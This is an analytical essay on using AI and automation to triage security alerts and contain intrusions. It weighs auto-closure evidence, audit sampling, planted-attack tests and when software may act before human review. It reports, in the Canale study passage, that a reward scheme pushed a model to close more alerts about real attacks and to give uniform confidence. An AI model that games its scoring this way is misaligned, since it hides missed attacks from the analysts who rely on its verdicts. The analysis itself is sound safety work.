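In 2023 Microsoft ran a randomised trial of Security Copilot, its GPT-4-based assistant, with 149 novice analysts. According to Ndichu and colleagues, those with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate, with the largest gain, 46.2%, in summarising incidents. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey or a usage log. But Microsoft was testing its own product, the trial was not blinded, and no independent group has replicated it. A single accuracy figure also combines missed attacks with false alarms, which have very different consequences. The results may not apply to experienced analysts, who have less to gain from help with unfamiliar commands.

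### Software that learns to close alerts

Alerts can be closed automatically without a language model. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system that learns from analysts' past triage decisions and closes alerts that analysts would probably have closed. Over six months in a working SOC, it cut the number of alerts shown to analysts by 61%, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. Two of the three researchers work for Sophos and the third works for Flare. Both companies sell security products.

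If the false negative rate is the share of real alerts that the system closed, then in a SOC with 18 real alerts a day, the system would wrongly close one about every four days. That would be a much lower miss rate than that of the volunteers in Layman and Roden's experiment, who typically failed to escalate about one real alert in seven. But the comparison makes the software look better than it is if the researchers took analysts' verdicts as the correct answers, because a system that copies analysts also copies their mistakes, and the test would count those mistakes as successes.

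DeepCASE, another system that Ndichu and colleagues review, keeps people somewhat more involved. It groups similar sequences of events, and an analyst judges each group instead of each alert. Its developers reported that this cut the workload by about 90%. The analyst can then close hundreds of alerts about the exchange-rate spreadsheet with one verdict or, if careless, hundreds about an attack that resembles it.

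Vendors sometimes publish figures that are hard to interpret. Rapid7 (2025), which sells SOC software and services, advertised a "99.93% benign alert closure rate" for its AI triage and described this elsewhere on the page as accuracy. The phrase could mean that the software closed 99.93% of benign alerts, but a program that closes every alert would score 100% on that measure. It could also mean that 99.93% of the alerts the software closed were benign, but that figure depends on how rare attacks are. At the Illinois centre, where about one alert in 10,000 related to a true attack, if a program closed every alert, 99.99% of the alerts it closed would be benign.

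A buyer should therefore ask what share of real attacks the software closes. Developers of newer systems treat this as the most important measure. *REFINE* (2026) describes an agent whose stated goal is to dismiss as many false alarms as possible without missing any real threat. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), the instructions for the model that gives the final verdict say that a closed alert might never be looked at again. They also say that finding no other suspicious events isn't enough reason to close an alert, because some attacks leave only one trace.

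A system's goal or instructions don't show how well it performs. Even if REFINE missed none of 100 known attacks in a test, it could miss up to about 3% of similar attacks in use.

In *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), several agents check an alert and escalate it if any one of them finds a reason to. Four of the seven researchers work for the vendor Fluency Security. The paper reports a false positive rate of 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent, but an investigation took about two and a half minutes instead of 45 seconds. The results table omits the share of real threats that the agents caught, although the researchers said they would report it. The definition of false positives is also confusing. Read literally, it counts alerts that the agents wrongly dismissed, and 14.2% would then be alarmingly high.

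### How many attacks automatic closure loses

The most detailed count of lost attacks comes from a simulation. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, modelled a large company's network on published descriptions of Google's systems, added attacks and ordinary activity, and had language models triage the alerts. In the main test, the detectors flagged 39 of 73 attacks. The models could close alerts they judged benign with at least 70% confidence.

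| Arrangement | False alerts a day reaching analysts | Alerts about attacks closed | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | None | None |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with stricter limits | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |

Both models closed about 90% of the false alerts, but they also closed every alert for 31–44% of the attacks that the detectors had found. The stricter limits required 90% confidence and kept the model from closing alerts with high risk scores, but they left at least one alert open for only six of the 17 attacks whose alerts had all been closed.

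Every event the models cited in these tests was real, but they classified events from the attacks as harmless. A SOC that only checks whether the AI tool's citations are genuine would miss this kind of mistake.

Canale got much better results by giving the model less to decide. In the improved design, fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model can close only the rest. Over three simulated two-day periods, the detectors found 127 attacks, and 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's decisions. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25 and cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts about attacks, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. In three new simulated periods, it lost four attacks.

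Training can also encourage a model to close too many alerts. Canale trained a small model with a points system that gave one point for closing a false alert, none for sending it to an analyst, minus one for closing an alert about an attack, and half a point for sending that to an analyst. If p is the probability of an attack, closing the alert earns an average of 1 − 2p points and sending it on earns 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%. Under this scoring, a missed attack is only one and a half times as bad as a needless investigation. At the ten-to-one ratio used earlier, an analyst would investigate any alert with more than a 9% chance of being an attack.

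Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about kinds of attack it had not seen. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them, depending on the training run. Canale suggests that the points system caused the change but could not confirm this. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger had mixed results.

The study is a single-author preprint, and 65 of the 114 alerts in the main test were real, a far higher share than in a working SOC. Canale also notes that the simulated company logs everything, unlike real companies. The percentages probably won't carry over to a real SOC, but the study shows that a model can remove nearly all false alarms and still miss a large share of the attacks.

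A model can do worse than chance at choosing which alerts to review. *CT0* (2026) tested a security model on 1.59 million alerts combined into 47,064 groups, with enough time to review about a quarter of the groups. A random quarter would include about a quarter of the groups linked to attacks. *CT0* reports that the model's choices included 6.0% of them, while starting with the groups that contained the most alerts found 42.4%. The model saw only the type of alert and a rough count, so this result is weak evidence about agents that can search logs. It is still a good reason for a SOC to compare an AI tool with a simple ranking before buying the tool.

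### The case for automatic closure

Those who favour automatic closure argue that a SOC that can't examine all its alerts is already ignoring some real ones, and that software that reads everything might ignore fewer. Ndichu and colleagues describe how overloaded analysts cope by skimming for high severity ratings or switching off whole classes of alert, which leaves gaps that an attacker can use.

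The argument for letting a model close alerts is strong when a SOC is understaffed. In the worked example, four analysts who pick alerts at random open only three or four of the day's 18 real ones. If a model with the same error rates as Gemini 4 in Canale's main test closed alerts first, it would wrongly close six real ones a day, but the other 12 would reach analysts along with about 100 false ones. The analysts could examine all of these in about 19 of their 32 available hours, so they would open more than three times as many real alerts as they do by picking at random.

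The same model would make things worse for a SOC that already examines 90% of its alerts, because its analysts would open 12 of the 18 real alerts instead of about 16. Whether the model helps therefore depends as much on the share of alerts that currently go unread as on the model's quality.

An understaffed SOC could also use the model to rank its alerts without closing any. Analysts would start with the same 112 alerts and spend the remaining 13 hours on the next 80 or so. If analysts work equally well either way, ranking catches at least as many attacks as automatic closure. The alerts nobody reached stay open, so managers can count them, whereas automatic closure records them as harmless. Software that learns from closed tickets, as AACT does, might then treat some missed attacks as examples of normal activity.

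After reviewing 87 core studies, Ndichu and colleagues conclude that the evidence "does not yet support fully autonomous AI decision-making" for critical security operations. They point out that analysts know the organisation and can recognise threats that were absent from a model's training data, and that few of the studies took place in working SOCs. Four of the five researchers work for a Japanese government research institute, and the survey includes alert-screening systems they developed. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a separate review of 100 papers, similarly finds that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with auditable behaviour or clear limits on their authority.

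Neither review shows that automatic closure is always a mistake. Closing alerts triggered by the company's own security scanner is low-risk if the software confirms their source, and people have written rules to do this for years. The evidence is weakest for letting a model assess and close alerts by itself in a SOC that cannot tell how many attacks it misses.

### Auditing alerts that nobody has seen

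The obvious way to check whether an AI system closes alerts correctly is to re-examine some of the closed ones. Suppose a system closes 10,000 alerts and an auditor finds no mistakes in a random sample of 300. Up to about 1% of the closures, or 100 alerts, may still be wrong.

If 1% of the closures are wrong, each alert in the sample has a 99% chance of being a correct closure, and the chance that all 300 are correct is:

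0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Finding no mistakes in a sample of 300 closed alerts would be quite surprising if more than 1% of all closures were wrong, but not if 0.5% were. Statisticians call 1% the upper limit at 95% confidence. When a sample contains no mistakes, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of alerts examined.

When attacks are rare, a model can close a large share of the real alerts even though fewer than 1% of its closures are mistakes. In the worked example with Gemini 4's error rates, the model would take about 11 days to close 10,000 alerts, and about 70 of them would be real. A sample of 300 closures would contain two of these on average, with a 12% chance of containing none. An auditor who found two mistakes in the sample could truthfully report that 99.3% of the sampled closures were correct, although the model had closed more than a third of the real alerts.

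A random sample is even less useful where attacks are as rare as at the Illinois centre. If only one of the 10,000 closed alerts is a real attack, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it, so a program that closed every alert would nearly always pass the audit.

To lower the limit from 100 wrong closures to ten, the auditor would have to examine about 2,600 of the 10,000 alerts without finding a mistake, which would take over 430 hours at ten minutes each. Both limits hold only if the auditor recognises every mistake, which is unlikely because almost every alert in the sample is harmless.

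### Risk-weighted samples

An auditor can make better use of the same 300 checks by devoting more of them to the closures where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 alerts concern payment systems, administrator accounts or other critical machines. A simple random sample would include about 15 of them, and even if the auditor found no mistakes in those 15, up to about 90 of the 500 closures could still be wrong. If the auditor examines 200 of the 500 and finds no mistakes, that limit falls to about five.

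That leaves only 100 checks for the other 9,500 alerts, so the limit for those rises to about 280 wrong closures. The SOC accepts more uncertainty about spare laptops in return for less about the payment system. To estimate the total number of mistakes, the auditor has to weight the results. Each mistake found among the critical alerts counts as two and a half, because the auditor examined two in five, and each mistake found among the others counts as 95.

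The auditor could also concentrate on closures where the model's stated confidence was lowest, but this helps only if the model is wrong more often when that confidence is low. Every model that Canale fine-tuned output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer. More useful signs of risk come from outside the model, such as a new detection rule, a log that was missing during the investigation or a second alert about the same machine. Some of the sample should always be random, because the auditor can't predict every kind of mistake.

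Confirmed incidents provide another check. When a SOC discovers an attack, it can search the closed alerts for earlier signs of it and find out why the system dismissed them. This takes little work, but it only covers attacks that the SOC discovers.

### Planted attacks

A SOC can use planted attacks to test triage software as well as analysts. Its testers carry out a simulated attack, or add realistic traces of one to the logs, and check whether the software closes the resulting alerts. If the software closes every alert for ten of 100 planted attacks that triggered alerts, its loss rate for attacks of that kind is about 10%. This method works however rare real attacks are. The SOC can run hundreds of these tests without taking up analysts' time, as long as it removes any test alerts left open before they reach the analysts' queue.

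The SOC also has to keep planted alerts out of the system's training data, or the system may learn to recognise the tests. As with a clean sample, if none of 100 planted attacks are lost, the true loss rate could still be about 3%.

The choice of attacks affects the result even more. Canale's improved design found 88% of attacks of the kinds its rules had been tuned on, but only 17% of other kinds. Most of that difference arose in the detection rules, before anything reached the language model. A SOC that plants only familiar attacks would get a result close to 88% and might believe it applied to every attack. The tests should include attacks written after the system was set up, by someone who hasn't seen its rules.

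## When a system may act before a person has looked

An organisation can plant attacks to measure how often software wrongly closes an alert. Software that can isolate machines and lock accounts can also disrupt harmless work by acting on a false alarm. The organisation can guard against this by requiring review before action. With review after action, the system acts at once and a person then confirms or reverses what it did.

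The argument for review before action has four premises:

1. Alerts are often wrong.
2. Acting on a wrong alert does harm.
3. People who review alerts catch the errors.
4. Waiting for the review costs less than the errors it prevents.

The argument needs all four, and each can be true for one kind of response and false for another.

### Precision at the moment of action

Most alerts are false. In the worked example, only 1.8% were real. But an organisation can limit automatic action to cases with strong evidence, such as when two independent detectors agree. In the same example, that agreement raised the probability of an attack to 94%.

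In outline, Microsoft's Defender software combines alerts from across an organisation and isolates a device only after reaching a high-confidence verdict. Microsoft claims 99% precision for these verdicts, so about one isolation in 100 would affect a harmless machine.

The company doesn't explain how it measures precision or who judges whether an isolation was right. The figure may be lower in an organisation with unusual but legitimate software, such as the accounts department's exchange-rate spreadsheet. For a few months, a cautious customer could have the software only record what it would have isolated, and ask analysts to check each case. A small organisation might see too few cases to learn much.

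### The Entra lockouts of April 2025

Entra ID is Microsoft's service for managing an organisation's accounts and logins. Over a weekend in April 2025, it locked people at many organisations out of their accounts because it had wrongly flagged their credentials as leaked.

*An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reproduces a statement in which Microsoft's support team explained the cause. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft discovered that its internal logs contained some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in without re-entering a password. It cancelled the tokens as a precaution, but accidentally generated alerts that those users' credentials might have been compromised. Entra blocked accounts in response to the alerts.

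The explanation doesn't quite match the logs. Microsoft dated the alerts to Sunday 20 April, but a TechRadar writer who was locked out found that the trouble had begun at 05:01 UTC on Saturday. A component called MACE Credential Revocation had appeared in the organisation's system less than a minute earlier, and many administrators blamed it. According to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025), Microsoft told others that a regional outage was the cause, although nobody had reported one. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed to TechRadar that the company had generated the alerts by mistake.

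Each lockout was easy to reverse. An administrator could mark the user as safe or reset the password, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025). The larger problem was that one supplier's mistake affected many organisations at once, and the people who had to fix it were at home for the Easter weekend.

A reviewer at one of these organisations might have accepted the alerts despite the evidence against them, but chosen a milder response than a lockout, such as asking the user for a new password at the next login. One administrator noticed that about half a dozen blocked users had little in common, had no suspicious logins and all used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Petri noted that the lockouts also affected people who had no password to leak. But the Office 365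 article's author suspected a false alarm and changed the password anyway, because ignoring the alert wasn't worth the risk. A single check at Microsoft before the alerts went out would have been more effective than thousands of separate checks by its customers.

### What reviewers catch and what they lose

Most of the practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted people, not language models, to make core decisions such as detecting and analysing attacks. But a human reviewer can mistakenly approve action against a harmless machine or refuse action against a real attack.

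Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, simulated the trade-off between them. In their model, three detectors monitor the same events, 2% of which are attacks, and any one detector can raise an alert. Analysts review a random share of the alerts, and software acts on the rest.

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks that lead to action | Harmless events that lead to action |
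|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Full review cuts the rate of wrong action from 0.126 to 0.007, but detection falls from 0.971 to 0.885. Detection falls because analysts are assumed to recognise only 90% of the real attacks they review. The detectors flag 98.4% of attacks, and 90% of that is 88.5%. If analysts recognised every real attack they reviewed, full review would not lower detection. If they recognised 86%, as the typical volunteer did in one group of Layman and Roden's experiment, detection would fall to about 85%.

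Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that full review is not optimal. This is true for detection alone, but wrong actions also do harm. In their model, 200 of 10,000 events are attacks. Moving from 12% review to full review misses about 17 more attacks and prevents about 1,170 wrong actions, or about 68 for each additional missed attack. Ignoring analysts' wages, full review is therefore worthwhile unless a missed attack does more than 68 times as much harm as a wrong action.

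Their equations don't support their further claim that the best amount of review lies somewhere between none and all. In the model, analysts pick alerts at random, so each extra review brings the same average benefit and loss as the one before. For any fixed set of costs, the best policy is therefore either to review as many alerts as possible or to review none. An intermediate amount makes sense if analysts review the most doubtful alerts first, but the model leaves this out.

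The simulation uses no data from a working SOC. It also assumes that analysts are as accurate with a full queue as with a short one, that every automatic action succeeds, and that a review takes no time. Its main limitation here is that it compares review with no review, so it doesn't test whether review should come before or after action. When review comes after action, the same analyst examines the same alert a few minutes later. If she would have wrongly cancelled the isolation of an infected laptop, she will probably wrongly release the laptop too. Her accuracy therefore has little effect on whether the software should act before or after she looks. That choice depends mostly on what happens while the alert is waiting for her.

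### How fast intruders spread

Security companies that publish measurements of attackers' speed include CrowdStrike (2026), ReliaQuest (2026), Sophos (2026) and Google's Mandiant (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). They all sell protection against attacks, so they benefit when customers believe that people alone are too slow.

| Source | What the company measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Time from first access to a second machine, criminal attacks in 2025 | Average 29 minutes, fastest 27 seconds |
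| ReliaQuest | Time until the attacker moves within the network, 2025 | Average 34 minutes, fastest 4 minutes |
| Sophos | Time from first access to the directory server | 3.4 hours |
| Kutscher | Time until the first intruder hands access to a second criminal group, 2025 | Median 22 seconds |

CrowdStrike's and ReliaQuest's averages are fairly close, although the companies have different customers. Both found that attackers were faster than in 2024. The older CrowdStrike estimate that the ICO cited in the Capita case was one hour and 58 minutes, about four times the current average. Data theft can start even sooner than these averages. In one 2025 intrusion it began within four minutes of first access, and CrowdStrike (2026) has since described a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

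In 2022 the hand-off took a median of more than eight hours, because the first group often had to find a buyer for its access. The figure is now 22 seconds because the first group commonly installs the second group's malware during the break-in. The second group can then start almost immediately, though it may wait. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025 involved such a hand-off.

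Attackers who get in quickly may also stay for a long time. Kutscher reports that intruders went undiscovered for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases. Ten minutes of review makes little difference when an intrusion has already lasted four months. The average times for moving to a second machine also exclude intruders who never reached one.

ReliaQuest says that organisations with automation contain threats in four minutes on average, while those that respond by hand take 16 hours. Analysis probably accounts for little of that time, since triage at the Eindhoven SOC took an estimated ten minutes. An organisation could remove most of the delay by having someone look at urgent alerts immediately. A ten-minute review that starts at once would finish well before the average intruder reaches a second machine, but too late to stop the fastest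 ones.

A review can't start until someone is available to do it. Sophos found that attackers released 88% of ransomware outside business hours. A SOC that works from nine to five might reasonably require review before action during the day and let software isolate laptops without it at night.

### Two attacks that software contained

QNET, an international direct-selling company with a small SOC, had an intrusion in which Defender isolated an employee's laptop without waiting for an analyst. The user had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker. Microsoft gives this timeline:

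- 09:23:20: the attacker's code runs, and two detection engines raise alerts within the same second.
- 09:25:02: Defender decides to isolate the device.
- 09:25:28: the device is off the network.

The isolation took 128 seconds, including 102 seconds to reach the decision. Microsoft reports no further malicious activity on the laptop and no attempt to reach another machine, before or after the isolation.

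This case is good evidence that automatic isolation can be fast and correct, but weaker evidence that the speed made a difference. The malicious code had run before the isolation, and nobody knows what the attacker would have done in the next ten minutes. An analyst who isolated the laptop at 09:35 might have had the same result. Microsoft also sells automatic isolation and chose which customer to write about, so it is unlikely to have published a case in which the system isolated a laptop by mistake.

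Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a large educational institution that shows the benefit of speed more clearly. By the fifth day, the attacker controlled several powerful accounts and tried to spread ransomware through Group Policy, which Windows administrators use to change settings on many computers at once. The attacker first created a policy that switched off Defender's protections, which raised an alert, and Defender automatically stopped devices from accepting new policies for a while. About ten minutes later, the attacker created a second policy to install the ransomware, but it encrypted no machines.

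An analyst who started a ten-minute triage at the first alert would have finished just as the attacker released the ransomware. The automatic response kept the first policy from reaching about 85% of devices, but the attacker still encrypted some machines by sending ransomware to them directly over the network. Microsoft says it fully protected roughly 97% of the devices the attacker tried to encrypt.

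The attack also shows a limit of automatic containment. Defender raised alerts on the first day and blocked five stolen accounts on the second, yet the attacker still had others three days later. Blocking the five slowed him down, but someone still had to find the rest. Microsoft doesn't describe what the institution's staff did during those three days.

### A threshold for acting first

An organisation can compare the two possible mistakes with a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that the alert shows a real attack. Let C be the loss from acting wrongly, such as the work an employee loses until somebody reconnects the laptop. Let L be the extra loss from waiting, which includes only the damage an attacker does while the alert awaits review by a person.

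Acting first has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because it does needless harm only when there is no attack. Waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Comparing the two gives a threshold of the same form as Chowdhury and Tanvir's rule for escalating alerts. Acting first is better when:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

With some illustrative figures, the threshold differs greatly between two machines:

| Machine | C, cost of acting wrongly | L, extra loss from waiting | Act first if p is above |
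|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's laptop | £200 | £20,000 | about 1% |
| Payroll server | £50,000 | £20,000 | about 71% |

The threshold for isolating the laptop is low because isolating it by mistake does little harm. The same alert might justify isolating the laptop immediately but calling a person about the server.

Both costs change with the circumstances. If an analyst can examine the laptop alert within minutes, L might be £2,000 instead of £20,000, and the threshold rises to about 9%. A wrong shutdown of the payroll server costs far more on the day before payday than the day after. An organisation can also lower C by choosing a milder action. If it blocks only the server's internet connections, staff can still run the payroll, and a mistake might cost £2,000. The threshold then falls from 71% to about 9%, provided the block stops the attacker equally well. Microsoft's isolation feature lets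 customers make this sort of exception for services they choose.

If Microsoft's 99% precision held for an organisation's payroll server, the formula would permit automatic isolation there too. Microsoft currently offers the feature only for workstations, which is sensible because average precision on those machines is weak evidence of precision on a server that behaves quite differently.

### Where the formula fails

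The formula treats every alert as a separate decision. In the worked example, the average alert has a 1.8% chance of being real, above the 1% threshold for isolating a laptop. If every alert concerned a laptop, the SOC would isolate about 1,018 laptops a day, 1,000 of them wrongly. The wrong isolations would cost £200,000 a day, but preventing £20,000 of damage for each of the 18 real alerts would apparently save £360,000, so the policy seems worthwhile.

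But the 18 alerts may come from only two attacks. If isolating one laptop stops each attack, the policy saves £40,000 a day but makes a net loss of £160,000. An organisation therefore has to count the further damage that one more isolation would prevent, given what it has already done.

Many errors at once also do more harm than the same number spread over time. A clerk who loses the use of one laptop can borrow another. If a faulty update isolates a thousand laptops in an hour, there are none to borrow, and the help desk can't answer the calls. The Entra lockouts were this kind of failure. High average precision offers little protection, because a system can be right 99 times out of 100 for a year and then make a thousand mistakes in one morning.

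An organisation can limit the damage with a cap, for instance by having the software stop and call a person after 20 isolations in an hour. But a real attack can also hit many machines at once. Defender applied its block on new policies to 700 devices at the educational institution, and a cap of 20 would have left most of them exposed. It makes sense to cap isolation strictly and allow a larger number of milder actions, such as a temporary freeze on new settings. An attacker might also set off false alerts to use up the cap or to make the software shut down the organisation's machines.

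Harm to people is hard to express as C. If software isolates a computer on a hospital ward, a nurse may be unable to open a patient's medication record. The hospital could put a price on that, but that figure wouldn't show that the patient bears the risk of a wrong isolation while the benefit of stopping the attack goes largely to others. The hospital can instead set a fixed rule that a clinician must confirm the ward can manage without such a machine before it is isolated. The law may also require human involvement in some decisions about people, such as locking a bank customer's account.

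The formula is also unreliable for irreversible actions. C is small for isolating a laptop because an analyst can reconnect it. If the software wipes the laptop, a later review can't restore the files, and the wipe may have destroyed the evidence the analyst needs. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, since nobody can take back stolen data. The best candidates for automatic action are therefore reversible steps that prevent an irreversible loss, such as isolating a laptop.

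### Approval, veto and expiry

An organisation can have a person review an action before or after the software takes it. Under prior approval, the software waits for a person to agree. With a veto period, it announces a planned action and carries it out after a few minutes unless someone objects. With an expiring action, it acts immediately but reverses the action after a set time unless someone confirms it.

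The three arrangements differ most when nobody responds:

| Arrangement | Before anyone responds | If nobody ever responds | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The attacker can continue | No action | Wiping a machine, or shutting down a hospital system |
| Five-minute veto | The attacker can continue for five minutes | The action goes ahead and stays in place | Isolating a payroll server while its owner is on duty |
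| Expiring action | The software has already acted | The action ends when the time runs out | Isolating a laptop at night |

A veto period helps only if someone is likely to use it. Take the payroll server, and suppose that a five-minute delay costs £1,000 in a real attack, while waiting for approval costs the full £20,000. Suppose also that the owner stops 60% of wrong shutdowns in time and never stops a correct one. The expected cost of a wrong shutdown falls from £50,000 to £20,000. Compared with prior approval, the veto period saves £19,000 in a real attack, so it is the better choice when:

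p > 20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 19,000) ≈ 51%

That is well below the 71% needed for immediate action. But if the owner is asleep and stops nothing, the threshold rises to about 72%, because the five-minute veto window only gives the attacker more time.

The veto also has to come from the right person. The user of a flagged laptop knows whether she opened an invoice, but an intruder who controls her account could click "cancel" in her place. The software should therefore ask her by phone or on another device.

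A time limit on automatic isolation protects an employee whose laptop the software isolates by mistake on a Friday evening. Microsoft's automatic isolation expires for this reason, and staff can release the device earlier. But an infected laptop can also come back online if nobody looks at it in time. At Capita, staff took 58 hours to quarantine the first computer, so a 24-hour isolation would have ended more than a day before they acted.

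An expiring action therefore needs an escalation path that reaches someone before the isolation ends. The organisation can also make reconnection depend on the evidence. The software could reconnect a laptop with only one weak alert, but keep a laptop isolated if it has tried to contact the attacker again.

### Armed police

The same reasoning leads to a stricter rule when an alert could send armed police to a school. A wrong response can traumatise or kill someone, and nobody can undo that harm. If the gun is real, waiting can also lead to deaths. No value for C or L will settle the matter, but the formula still shows what someone who favours immediate dispatch has to believe.

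In the earlier example, an image that the detector scored at 95% had about a one in 2,600 chance of showing a gun. Calling armed police before review would be justified only if the extra harm from waiting, L, were more than 2,600 times as bad as a needless armed response. Even a school shooting may not meet that test, because L includes only the harm that happens during the review, and a trained reviewer can often judge a clear image within seconds. Calling the police without review would also mean about 2,600 needless armed responses for every real gun, and each response would carry some risk that an officer shoots a child.

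A veto period would be a poor choice here, because if the reviewer didn't respond, armed officers would be sent to a student based on an unchecked image. An expiring action doesn't work either, because a timer that can reconnect a laptop can't recall officers who have already drawn their guns. At Kenwood, even a cancellation by three people did not stop the police response.

Prior approval is the best of the three if the review is quick. The system can send the image to several reviewers one after another, giving each perhaps 15 seconds. While they look, it can take steps that are easier to reverse, such as locking the outside doors or opening a line to the police dispatcher. Locking the doors could trap students with an attacker already inside, so each school has to decide in advance which steps are safe.

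Reviewers will sometimes be unsure, and an answer of "can't tell" should not cancel the alert. Reviewers would miss one real gun in ten if they recognised guns at the rate the simulation assumed for attacks. An unsure reviewer could check a second camera or call a staff member who knows the student. A person who sees a gun directly should call the police without waiting for a camera check.

The school also needs a rule for when no reviewer answers. It could then call the police and tell them that nobody has checked the image, so officers know how weak the evidence is. If three reviewers each answer 80% of the time, independently, only about 21 of 2,600 false alerts would reach the police unreviewed.

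Mass errors are possible here too. Suppose a vendor installs a faulty update at 300 schools overnight, and on a rainy morning the detector starts mistaking a common brand of umbrella for a rifle. If the software called the police directly, officers could be on their way to dozens of schools within minutes, leaving few for a real emergency. Human reviewers would see that the images showed umbrellas and could dismiss the alerts before anyone called the police.
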